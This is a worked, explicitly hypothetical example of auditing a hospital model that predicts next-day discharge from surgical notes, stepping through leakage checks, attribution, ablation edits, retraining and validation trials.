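Suppose a hospital wants a model to give surgeons a second opinion at 6 p.m. on the day of an operation about whether the patient will go home the next day. The auditors have records of 1,000 past operations, after which 220 patients did so. On the files that the developers prepared, the model's AUROC is 0.88. All the figures in this example are invented. The auditors begin with the tests that could invalidate the later ones:

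| Order | Question | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model have information from after 6 p.m.? | Time replay |
| 2 | Do the files give away the outcome without their wording? | A model that sees only note counts, types and lengths |
| 3 | Which words might the model depend on? | Attribution, read with clinicians |
| 4 | Does it depend on them? | Edits, with neutral edits for comparison |
| 5 | Does it add to what the surgeons wrote? | Separate scores for patients with and without a forecast |
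| 6 | Does a corrected model still use the forecasts? | Retraining, then new edits |
| 7 | Does it work elsewhere and in real use? | Later patients, another hospital, then a silent trial |

When the auditors rebuild every file as it stood at 6 p.m. and retrain the model, its AUROC falls to 0.80. The second test, which uses a model that sees only the number, type and length of the notes, explains the drop. This model scores 0.79 on the developers' files but 0.58 on the rebuilt ones, so the set of notes included in the developers' files leaked the outcome. A ranking of words would not have shown this, and any attribution scores for the original model would now be useless.

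The auditors compute attribution scores on the retrained model's worst mistakes and review the top words with a surgeon and two nurses. They find two leads: forecasts such as "home tomorrow", and one surgeon's initials, RK.

Of the 1,000 notes, 300 contain a forecast of discharge the next day. Removing the forecast in all its wordings lowers the average prediction for these patients from 0.50 to 0.28, while removing another sentence of similar length lowers it by only 0.01, so the model depends on the forecasts. Replacing the initials RK with another surgeon's has almost no effect, but RK also uses a distinctive template, which could carry the same information. The auditors therefore change the initials and the template together. The prediction still hardly changes, so they drop this lead.

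The forecasts were right for 150 of the 300 patients, and 70 of the other 700 also went home the next day. A rule that only checks whether a note contains a forecast would have an AUROC of

(150 × 630 + ½ × (150 × 150 + 70 × 630)) / (220 × 780) ≈ 0.74.

The model's 0.80 is not much better. Its AUROC is 0.70 among patients without a forecast and 0.62 among those with one. The relevant figure for a surgeon who has written "home tomorrow" is 0.62, because it measures how well the model distinguishes correct forecasts from mistaken ones. The two groups contain different kinds of patients, so the gap between them doesn't measure the influence of the forecasts.

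Since the hospital wants a second opinion, the auditors remove the forecasts from both the training notes and the notes the model will read in use, then retrain the model. They also train a control model with the same number of random sentences removed. Then they add wordings not on their removal list, such as "taxi booked for ten", to see whether the new model has learned to use those instead. If its predictions jump, they extend the list and repeat the step.

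If the model passes, the auditors test it on patients from the following year and at a second hospital, where they replay the records again in case that hospital's files have the same fault. A silent trial, in which surgeons don't see the model's predictions, comes last because it takes months. If the model can still identify the surgeons' mistaken forecasts, the hospital can run a controlled trial in which some surgeons see the predictions, to find out whether they make better decisions.
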